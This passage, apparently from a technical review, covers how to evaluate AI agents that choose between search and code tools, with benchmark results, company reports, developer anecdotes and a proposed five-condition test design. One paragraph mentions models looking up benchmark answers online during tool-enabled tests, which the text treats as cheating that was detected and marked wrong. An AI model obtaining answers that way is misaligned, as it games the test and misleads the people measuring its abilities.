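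Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, found even less effect on results. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted every task nine times, three times with each of three sets of tools. All three sets let the agent run code. On 93 computation tasks, such as processing data files, Claude Code had the same outcome in all nine runs for 90% of tasks, and Codex did for 95%. On 100 software repairs, the figures were 74% and 79%.

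The computation tasks are closer to counting suppliers, and agreement on them was very high. But they were easy for these agents. Claude Code passed 92 of the 93 in at least two of three runs with every set of tools, which left few chances for its runs to disagree. The study also had no condition that ruled out code, so it can't show how much of the consistency came from running code.

A model must be able to write code in the form the harness expects. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as Python scripts with calls in JSON. Scripts did at least as well for 11 of 14 models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a new line, so any script longer than one line crashed. This failure would at least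 be easy to find, because a user would see it repeatedly.

Scripts also avoided a limit on the number of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped issuing JSON calls altogether when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but a script handled 100. The test used dummy tools that only recorded the model's calls, so it measured whether the calls were right, not whether the agent computed anything correctly.

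### Repeated searches and reworded requests

Agents also vary between runs when they choose their own searches. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran a working search agent ten times on each of 739 questions about product documentation. The agent found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%, so for 18.5% of questions, it found the page in some runs but not others.

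For every pair of runs that gave different answers, the researchers then looked for the first step at which the runs differed. In 44% of pairs that step was the search, and in 20% the difference was simply the number of searches the agent issued in its first round. These shares are approximate because a language model judged which answers differed. They are consistent with the company-filings test, in which vector search ran once in a fixed way and had the same outcome in every run. A database query over a whole table also doesn't require the model to decide how many searches to run, although the model can still write a different query each time.

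The agent's extra searching didn't make it better at finding the page. It found the page 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.8% for a simpler system that searched once. Its answers were more complete, but the documents supported a smaller share of its claims (83% compared with 96%).

Newer models are not clearly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, and found that consistency had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. *EvoWeb* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5's overall score on web development tasks varied less over three runs than those of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. However, the *AgentLens* runs show that a steady average can hide a lot of variation in individual results.

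Rabanser and colleagues also gave each model five rewordings of every task, and separately made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Most models handled the failures well, but some were much more sensitive than others to rewording. The researchers kept the tools fixed within each benchmark, so the results don't show whether code execution would help. It could help only partly, because the model would still have to turn each wording into the right query.

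## Reports from developers and from systems in use

Companies that sell agents and tools have published their own figures on code execution, often for newer models than those used in the controlled experiments. However, these companies choose which results to publish, and they often change several parts of a system at once. Individual developers have described failures in their own systems. Their accounts show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

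### Keeping tool results out of the model's context

Anthropic describes the steps of programmatic tool calling, the feature introduced earlier, as follows:

1. The model writes a Python script that treats each permitted tool as a function.
2. The script runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.
3. When the script calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and sends back the result.
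4. The result goes to the script, not to the model, and the script carries on, perhaps through dozens more calls.
5. When the script ends, the model receives only its final output.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) estimates that, in a budget check on 20 employees, keeping the expense lines in the sandbox cuts the data reaching the model from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

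Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) reports a larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. The figure comes from a worked example of copying a meeting transcript into a customer record, not from a test on a set of tasks. Anthropic attributes the reduction to loading only the tool descriptions the agent needs, which can be done without processing any data in code. Its separate tool search feature also looks up descriptions on demand, and in Anthropic's example it cuts the tokens used before any work begins from 77,000 to 8,700.

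The saving also depends on how the agent used tools before. Willison (2025), in a comment on *Code execution with MCP*, preferred command-line programs to MCP for coding agents. An agent that already uses those programs instead of MCP has fewer tool descriptions to remove.

In another of Anthropic's examples, a script fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and passes only five to the model. This is efficient, but the model can no longer detect problems in the other 9,995 rows, such as a mistyped region.

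Cloudflare's *Code Mode* documentation and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* documentation describe the same design, though OpenAI's version uses JavaScript instead of Python. Both companies recommend direct calls for simple jobs. OpenAI also recommends them for searches in which each result should influence the model's next decision, but Anthropic lists search among the best uses for code.

The two recommendations differ less than they seem to. In Anthropic's system, the model can write a short script, read the output and then write another, so it still makes decisions between rounds of searching. But it doesn't see the results its script discarded.

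### Accuracy and cost in Anthropic's tests

In February 2026, Anthropic applied this design to web search. The model writes code that filters search results and web pages before any of the text enters its context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports results on two benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. Each BrowseComp question has one answer that is deliberately hard to find. DeepSearchQA questions have many answers, so Anthropic scores them with F1.

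The table combines these results with Anthropic's earlier tests from November 2025 and two undated ones from its documentation. Anthropic doesn't name the models in the last four rows.

| Test | Model | Without code | With code | Cost or tokens with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | Lower cost |
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | Higher cost |
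| DeepSearchQA, F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | Lower cost |
| DeepSearchQA, F1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | Higher cost |
| Internal knowledge retrieval | Not named | 25.6% | 28.5% | Not given |
| "GIA" benchmarks | Not named | 46.5% | 51.2% | Not given |
| Project management with 75 tools | Not named | No change in accuracy | No change in accuracy | 38% fewer billed input tokens |
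| τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | Not named | No change in score | No change in score | About 8% higher cost |

Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11% in the web search results, meaning 11 percentage points. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and if Anthropic used them all, Sonnet's 13-point gain is about seven times its standard error.

Anthropic's web search tests come closer than most company reports to isolating the effect of code. The models could search the web in both conditions but could filter the results with code in only one, and they had no other tools. But a script can also run many searches in a loop, so some of the gain may come from searching more. Anthropic doesn't report how many searches the models ran in each condition.

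In the November 2025 tests, average use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Using fewer tokens didn't always lower the cost. Filtering cut input tokens by an average of 24% but made Opus 4.6 more expensive to run, probably because the model had to write the filtering code, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

The last two rows of the table show the feature's limits. On τ²-bench, each turn involves only one or two tool calls, so a script has little to combine or filter, and writing it uses extra tokens. The project management result shows that an agent can use far fewer tokens without becoming more accurate. Anthropic's figures therefore support using code when tool results are long or numerous, but not for every tool call. They are all averages, so they don't show whether code made the agents more consistent across runs.

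### Two ways of filtering the same search

Tavily, which sells a search service for agents, built a rival to Anthropic's code-based filtering. It is a file of instructions for a coding agent to pass Tavily's search results through a short Python program. Agarwal (2026), in *Dynamic Filtering*, tested it on all 900 DeepSearchQA questions with Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.7%. Anthropic had reported 59.4% for the same model with its own filtering.

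The 13-point difference could come from the systems' different search services, instructions or harnesses, but not from having code, since both systems filter with it. The difference is about twice the 6.8 points that Sonnet 4.6 gained when Anthropic added filtering.

Agarwal also ran both systems on the same 50 questions, with a limit of ten minutes per question:

| System | F1 | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
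|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily's search and instructions | 77.9% | 413,000 | $0.37 |
| Anthropic's programmatic tool calling | 50.8% | 1,460,000 | $4.65 |

Anthropic's system did worse here than Sonnet 4.6 did without filtering in Anthropic's own test. Agarwal saw repeated syntax errors and other failures in its runs, which would waste tokens and could use up the ten minutes. The comparison comes from a competitor and covers few questions, so it is weak evidence about which product is better, but it shows that code-based filtering can perform badly when the model's scripts keep failing.

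The article's example filter, for a search about solid-state battery companies, keeps only lines that contain "production", "factory" or "partner", and then only the first five from each page. Agarwal says that such filters are more than lists of keywords, but this one would drop a line about a company opening a new plant. The keyword rules that coding agents used to label text have the same weakness, except that here the rule determines what the model reads.

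Other settings also affect these scores. In *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, Li (2026) explains how to match Anthropic's published results, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the example. The method combines programmatic tool calling with maximum effort, a three-million-token budget and compaction, in which a model summarises a conversation that has grown too long. With the standard compaction instructions, the summary may leave out the original question. The agent then often asks the user to repeat it and scores zero. Li, who works at Anthropic, says harness settings are a common reason outside testers get lower scores.

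A researcher who uses Anthropic's current web search tool in a "search only" condition could accidentally be testing search with code. According to Anthropic's documentation, versions of the tool from February 2026 onwards filter with code by default, and developers have to change a setting to get plain search.

### Scores with and without tools

AI companies often publish a model's scores on the same benchmark with and without tools, but "tools" usually means several things at once. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tools were web search, page fetching, code execution and programmatic tool calling, and the model could also compact its context and use up to three million tokens. We therefore can't tell from these scores how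 much each of these contributed to the eight-point gain.

With search, unlike with code alone, the model may also find the benchmark's answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and marked confirmed cases of looked-up answers as wrong. In an earlier system card, Anthropic had lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases. Known cheating therefore had little effect on that score, although a check can miss cases.

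Some results are for Python without search. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, discusses the scores that Anthropic published with those models in June 2026. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about real PDF documents, Fable 5 passed 29.8% under strict marking. It scored 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. If the last two scores use the same harness and marking, Python added about 15 points. The larger rise from 29.8% to 72.7% did not involve Python, and a change in the marking may account for part of it. Python also helped every model on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark.

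These results agree with the controlled tests of current models on constraint puzzles, in which Python still helped most of the models. They are less informative about counting and filtering records, because a PDF task can also require reading a chart or judging what a passage means.

### The same query 254 times

The software company Funnel has an internal agent that answers questions about its finances, products and customers. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a trial in which Funnel randomly assigned each new task to either the open model GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus. But GLM made 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer to finish.

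GLM repeated a successful SQL query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. Catovic attributes one of these cases, without saying which, to the tool showing only the first 20 rows of any result. The model kept running the query to get the rest. The database returned no error, so the model had no signal that repeating the query was useless.

Such a preview gives a database the same coverage problem as passage search, but only when the model fetches records and counts them itself. In the supplier example, suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 suppliers are in the North region. If an agent queries the database for all 6,000 so that it can count the late ones, it receives 20 rows, or 0.3% of what it needs, and repeating the query returns the same 20. If it queries for the number of late suppliers instead, the result is a single row, which fits in the preview.

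GLM apparently detected that it needed more than 20 rows. A model that treated the preview as the full result would have made one call and might have confidently given a wrong answer, which would be much harder to spot than 254 identical queries.

The trial's random assignment makes its averages more trustworthy than most company anecdotes, but Catovic doesn't give the number of tasks. The two loops total 367 calls. If both occurred in the trial and GLM handled about 50 tasks, they would account for seven of the eight extra calls per task, and GLM's typical behaviour would be close to Opus's. Comparing medians would test this. The article also has no accuracy figures, so it can't show which model gave better answers.

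Catovic mainly blames the harness. It had too few safeguards against repeated calls, and some of Funnel's saved instructions named database tables and fields that didn't exist. Opus worked around most of these faults. GLM-5.2 later performed well too, though Catovic doesn't say which change caused the improvement.

The non-profit Bayes Impact had a similar experience when it added Gemma 4, a small open model, to its system. Bayes Impact's *Why we test every tool with a mid-range model first* says that the developers first blamed Gemma for using their retrieval tool badly. They then concluded that the tool was needlessly difficult to use and that the Gemini model they had used before had been compensating for this. In both cases, a fault in the tool became visible only when the model changed.

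### A trial that almost tested the wrong tool

In September 2026, Adrian Saxton built a new search tool for a set of agents at home and planned to compare it with the old one over two weeks. In *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, Saxton (2026) reports checking beforehand that every agent's instructions named the new tool and told the agent to use the old one only as a fallback. Saxton also called the new tool directly, and it returned a correct answer.

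On the first day, Saxton ran one job as the system normally would, on a schedule and with only a scheduled job's permissions. The agent's call to the new tool was refused because Saxton had never added the tool to the permitted list. The direct call had not revealed the problem because it bypassed the permission check. Adding one line to the permissions fixed this, and the same job then returned results from the new tool.

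Without that run, every scheduled agent would have followed its instructions and switched to the old tool. The answers would have looked normal, and only one line in each transcript would have shown the problem. After two weeks, Saxton would have compared the old tool with itself and found no difference.

This was a near miss in one person's home system and involved two search tools, but the same fault could affect a comparison of search and code. If agents in the code condition lacked permission to run Python and searched instead, both conditions would score about the same, and the experimenter might conclude that code doesn't help.

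A limit on tool use can distort a test in a similar way. Li warns that when an agent exceeds Anthropic's limits on search requests, the main request still succeeds and the error appears only inside the tool's result. The model usually tries again, but over a full benchmark the score can fall even though no main request failed. Li recommends checking the transcripts for these errors and running fewer questions at once.

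## How to evaluate an agent's choice of tool

An evaluation of an agent that has both search and code should measure how well it does with each tool and how many questions it gets wrong because it chose the wrong tool. Cao and colleagues came close to this by comparing a search agent, a coding agent and a coding agent with an added retriever, but the prompts and harnesses also differed. A cleaner test would change only the tools and the instructions about using them.

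### A design with five conditions

1. Write questions of at least two types, such as lookups and counts, and have people check the answers without relying on either tool.
2. Fix the model version, its settings, the harness, the records and the budget for each question.
3. Put every question to the agent several times under each of the five conditions below, starting each run from a fresh copy of the data.
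4. Do all of this twice, once with the records as raw text and once with the same facts in a clean table.
5. Check the logs to confirm that the tools worked and to see how often the agent used them.

| Condition | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| No tool | The question and as many records as fit in the prompt |
| Search only | A tool that returns passages and can't count or run scripts |
| Code only | Python or SQL over the same records, with no separate search tool |
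| Free choice | Both tools |
| Assigned choice | Both tools, plus an instruction to use search for lookups and code for counts |

The assigned-choice prompt should still describe both tools. If the experimenter removed the unneeded tool, this condition would repeat the single-tool conditions and would not detect errors caused by the presence of an unneeded tool.

The budget should limit money or tokens, not tool calls. The E-Bench agents made far fewer calls when they could run code, so a limit on calls would have mainly hampered the agents that couldn't.

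Identical rules can still help one condition more than another. In the company-filings test, Amin allowed text-to-SQL and GraphRAG one repair each if a query caused an error or returned nothing. GraphRAG used its repair far more often because a graph query that missed its target usually returned nothing, whereas an SQL query that was too broad returned many wrong rows and didn't qualify for a repair.

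Varying the form of the data separates the effect of computation from the effect of access to clean data. Suppose an agent answers 50 counting questions, with these invented numbers of correct answers:

| | Raw text | Clean table |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0 | 10 |
| Code only | 40 | 48 |

If an experiment compared search on raw text with code on a clean table, as the solar-cell study largely did, code would appear to add 48 answers. When both tools use the same data, code adds 40 answers on raw text and 38 on the table. The remaining 8 to 10 come from using the table instead of raw text.

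Evaluators should check the logs for a successful call made with the agent's own permissions, since an agent that lacks a permission can switch to another tool without any visible sign. They should also check that the call returned real data. While preparing the company-filings test, Amin found that a faulty filter had returned none of the eight passages requested, although 164 matched, so vector search was briefly scored without any retrieved text. A limit on answer length had also cut off citations, which turned passes into failures. Amin had stored every answer, so after an error in the answer key was corrected, the answers could be re-marked without running the tests again.

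If a tool was broken, the experimenter should fix it and repeat the affected runs. If the tool worked but the agent ignored it, the experimenter should keep those runs in the results. Dropping them would remove some kinds of question more than others, because agents tend to use code on harder tasks.

### The cost of a wrong choice

The invented results below are for 50 lookups and 50 counts on raw text.

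| Condition | Lookups right | Counts right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Search only | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Code only | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Free choice | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Assigned choice | 44 | 38 | 82 |

Someone who compared only search with free choice would see the score rise from 45 to 70 and conclude that the agent uses its tools well. But it would have scored 75 with code alone, five points more than with both tools. Using search for every lookup and code for every count would give 45 + 40 = 85. The tool-choice loss is the difference between this figure and the free-choice score:

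tool-choice loss = best single-tool score for each question type, added up − free-choice score = 85 − 70 = 15

In the assigned-choice condition, the prompt told the agent which tool to use and it scored 82, so 12 of the 15 lost points come from leaving the decision to the agent. A better instruction, or a program that sorts questions by type, might recover those 12 points. The other three come from having both tools and the longer prompt, or from chance.

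Similar measures are common in research on algorithm selection, the task of picking the best program for each input. *ASlib* (2015), a collection of benchmarks, defines the penalty as the gap between the chosen program's performance and the best program's. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) used a scale on which 0 means perfect choices and 1 means doing as well as always using the program that is best on average. The agent in the example would score (85 − 70) / (85 − 75) = 1.5, which is worse than always using the tool that is best on average.

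The result also depends on the mix of questions. With 90 lookups and 10 counts at the same success rates, search alone would score 81, free choice 78 and code alone 71. Search alone scores higher than code alone when lookups make up more than 80% of the questions. The mix in the test should therefore match what users ask, or the report should give success rates by question type so readers can apply their own mix.

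The loss can be negative because an agent with both tools can combine them. For example, it might search for the right file and then count its rows with a program, which an agent with only one of the tools cannot do.

### Choosing the better tool for each question

A standard based on the better tool for each question, rather than for each type of question, is inflated if the same runs decide which tool was better and supply its score. Suppose two tools each answer any question correctly half the time, independently and at random. Both fail on about a quarter of the questions, so at least one succeeds on the other 75%, which becomes the standard. But no way of choosing in advance can score more than 50% on average, so an agent that scores 50% would wrongly appear to lose 25 points through bad choices.

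If the tools succeed independently with chances p and q on every question, the apparent ceiling is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two interchangeable tools that are each right 80% of the time would appear to offer 96%.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe people, places and other things mentioned in real chat logs, and a judging model scored how factual the descriptions were. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Taking the better outcome for each item gave 0.94, which Wu and colleagues correctly call an upper bound that requires hindsight. But GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, so two runs would have differed somewhat even if searching made no difference. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 therefore reflects both bad choices and luck.

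An evaluator can estimate the luck by running the no-search condition twice and taking the better result for each item. If that also gave about 0.94, there would be no evidence that better choices could raise the score.

*Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) avoids the problem by defining the best program for an input as the one with the best expected performance, not the one that won a particular run. An agent evaluation can approximate this by running each tool perhaps ten times on every question, using five runs to choose the tool and the other five to score it. The two random tools would then score about 50%, as they should. A choice based on five runs will sometimes be wrong, so this method tends to underestimate the true ceiling. Choosing one tool for each question type mostly avoids the problem, because each choice in the example is based on 50 questions.

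### What to report

For each condition, a test should report:

- accuracy for each type of question
- pass^k, with k of at least three
- the shares of confident falsehoods, admitted gaps and refusals
- the cost per question and per correct answer

For free choice, it should also report the tool-choice loss.

Counting falsehoods separately can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and states 30 falsehoods, while another answers 65 correctly and declines to answer the other 35. If a falsehood does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the first agent scores 70 − 30c and the second scores 65. The second is better if c is more than one-sixth, and c is probably much higher than that for figures that go to a board.

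Total tokens and tokens per passing attempt can also rank tools differently. In the company-filings test, vector search used the fewest tokens overall, about 118,000 compared with 144,000 for text-to-SQL. But it passed so rarely that it used about 13,100 tokens per passing attempt, compared with 4,000 for text-to-SQL.

### How many questions a test needs

If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

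1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Sen and colleagues compared grep with vector search on 116 questions. At 80% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. For one question type with 50 questions, the margin is 11 points. Even zero correct answers out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

Running the same questions again reduces the error from the model's randomness, but not the error from having happened to choose easy or hard questions. The table shows the margins for three agents with 80% accuracy:

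| Agent | 116 questions, one run | 116 questions, ten runs | 1,160 questions, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same 80% chance on every question | ±7.3 | ±2.3 | ±2.3 |
| Varies equally between questions and between runs | ±7.3 | ±5.4 | ±2.3 |
| Always right on 80% of questions, always wrong on the rest | ±7.3 | ±7.3 | ±2.3 |

The E-Bench agents were close to the middle row, since their runs disagreed about half as often as they would have if every task had been equally hard. For agents like these, ten times as many questions help far more than ten times as many runs. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring pass^k, and they are enough when the test questions cover everything the agent will be asked to do, as with an agent that produces the same 20 figures every week.

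All five conditions use the same questions, so the margin of error for a difference depends on how many questions changed between right and wrong. In the worked example, code alone beat free choice by 5 points. At least 15 questions must have changed, because free choice got 5 more lookups right and 10 fewer counts. Even with no other changes, the margin is 7.5 points, so the result does not establish that code alone is better. If answers changed at the same rates, a test would need about 460 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tool-choice loss of 15 points has a margin of at least 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

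These calculations treat each question as independent, but questions from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. For example, the 50 translation requests in Paturi and colleagues' test of unneeded tools included only 30 distinct ones.

### What existing tests of tool choice score

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates tests of whether a model writes a valid tool call from tests of whether it should make one. The best-known test, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), does some of both. It checks a call by breaking it into its function name and arguments and comparing their structure with the expected call. This method is quick and repeatable, and it scales to thousands of functions.

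Some parts of BFCL score results instead of calls. *LoopTool* (2025) explains that BFCL's multi-turn tests compare the state of a simulated system with the expected state after each turn. This matters because a model can score almost perfectly on single calls and still fail longer conversations, as *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes.

BFCL also has an "irrelevance" category, in which none of the available tools fits the request. The irrelevance score is the share of these items on which the model correctly makes no call. Documentation for a testing toolkit, EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, lists 1,124 such items out of 5,106 in version 4. They make up the "hallucination" part of the test, which counts for 10% of the overall score. Zeng and colleagues found average irrelevance scores of 80.2% for leading commercial models and 62.5% for open ones, so models often make needless calls.

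An agent that correctly avoids calling a tool must still respond appropriately to the user. *UniACE* (2026), which combines several benchmarks in one framework, uses a judging model to score items where the agent shouldn't call a tool. The judge's instructions cover both general-knowledge questions and requests that the available tools can't handle, and it gives full marks for either answering directly or politely declining. Declining is right if the user wants live weather data that the agent can't get, but it is a failure if the user asks for the capital of Australia.

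In the unneeded-tool results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would rank second of the six models if scored only on withholding the tool, but it ranks last on correct answers. Paturi and colleagues could see this only because they had also asked every question without the tool, so they knew the models could answer. They recommend such a matched control for any test of agents with tools.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) examines what a model does when it shouldn't call a tool. It has 3,652 questions, each with four possible responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for missing information, or a statement that the tools can't help. Questions where the last response is correct are close to the tool's subject, such as a request for grades when the tool holds only student records. Many models of the time called tools that didn't exist. Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call 57% of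 the time when no tool was available.

*When2Call* identifies invented answers and tools, which BFCL's irrelevance score does not. But every question in *When2Call* needs a tool, so a direct answer always counts as wrong. The test therefore can't detect a model like Flash-Lite that refuses questions it could have answered without a tool.

*MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model recognises that it needs a tool and which tool it picks. One part has 1,040 queries about whether a tool is necessary. Another has 4,287 cases with 199 tools, including similar tools, tasks that need more than one and cases where none is suitable, according to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025). Tests of this kind need a correct choice for each question, which is reasonable for a weather tool and a currency converter, but search and code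 overlap. Either would work for the ten-row supplier file, while for 10,000 rows the better choice depends on how well the particular model writes queries.

### Measuring whether a model needed the tool

Two studies from 2026 replace fixed labels with measurements of each model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models attempt each question ten times without tools. They classed a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once, then checked whether the model called the tool when it was available.

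The models' decisions disagreed with these labels on 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, calling it unnecessarily on 38% of the arithmetic problems and failing to call it when needed on 4%. Llama 3.2 3B mostly underused it, calling it unnecessarily on 15% and failing to call it when needed on 39%. A general instruction to use tools more, or to use them less, would therefore not help both models.

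The labels are strict because a single failure in ten attempts marks a question as needing a tool. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so many questions that it can nearly always answer will be labeled as needing a tool. That may suit a user who cares about consistency. But the disagreement rate doesn't measure lost accuracy, because a needless calculator call that returns the right number wastes only time and money.

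A model that needs help may not benefit from a particular tool. Wu and colleagues measure need by how the model does alone and benefit by the difference between its scores with and without the tool. They trained a small classifier to predict need from a model's internal activations and used it to decide when to call the tool. With web search, this raised Mistral Small 3.1's score from 0.70 to 0.79. On word problems with large numbers, it made Mistral use a calculator on 43% of problems, up from 5%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Perhaps the classifier identified problems that Mistral couldn't solve alone, but Mistral couldn't use the calculator well enough to solve them.

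Llama 3.2 3B did even worse with the same calculator. It called the tool on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When it was limited to the first 20% of the problems on which it chose the tool, it got 14% right. A test that rewarded calls on difficult problems would score this model highly for calls that lowered its accuracy. The five-condition design would expose the fault, because the model would also do badly with the tool alone.

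### Scoring outcomes and scoring the process

The case for scoring only outcomes is that an agent can reach the same right answer in several ways. An agent that counts correctly with `grep -c` may lose marks on a test that requires SQL, though the user is no worse off. Required methods also go out of date as models improve, since a calculation that needed Python last year may not need it now. Unnecessary tool calls already add to the cost, so deducting marks for them would count them twice.

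Scoring the process as well as the final answer is useful because the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong, or whether a right answer was luck. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues labelled each failed calculator run by its visible fault, such as too few steps, a failed call or a correct tool result that the model did not use. When the calculator returned the correct final answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 37 points but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 6. A better chain of calculations would therefore help Qwen3-4B much more and leave most of GPT-4.1-mini's errors in place, a difference that their accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

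Process labels can mislead too. Each failed run got only one label, chosen in a fixed order, so a run that stopped early and also used irrelevant evidence counted only as stopping early. The researchers also traced each wrong answer to the earliest condition in which the model had failed on that item. For Qwen3-4B, 21% of errors were already present when it answered in words, and 59% first appeared when it had a calculator that returned nothing useful. With only one run per condition, this method attributes a chance failure to whichever condition it happened in.

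Evaluators should judge which set-up is better by comparing outcomes, and use the process to help explain the difference. The exception is when the process itself matters, for example because the agent must cite its sources or must not open confidential files. A run that breaks such a rule should fail even if its answer is correct.

Process checks also help identify correct answers reached by unreliable methods. If an agent correctly reports that four of ten suppliers were late more than twice, it deserves full marks whether it read the rows or ran a query. But if the log shows that it read only the first 20 rows of a larger file and happened to get the right total, the same method will probably fail when the file changes.
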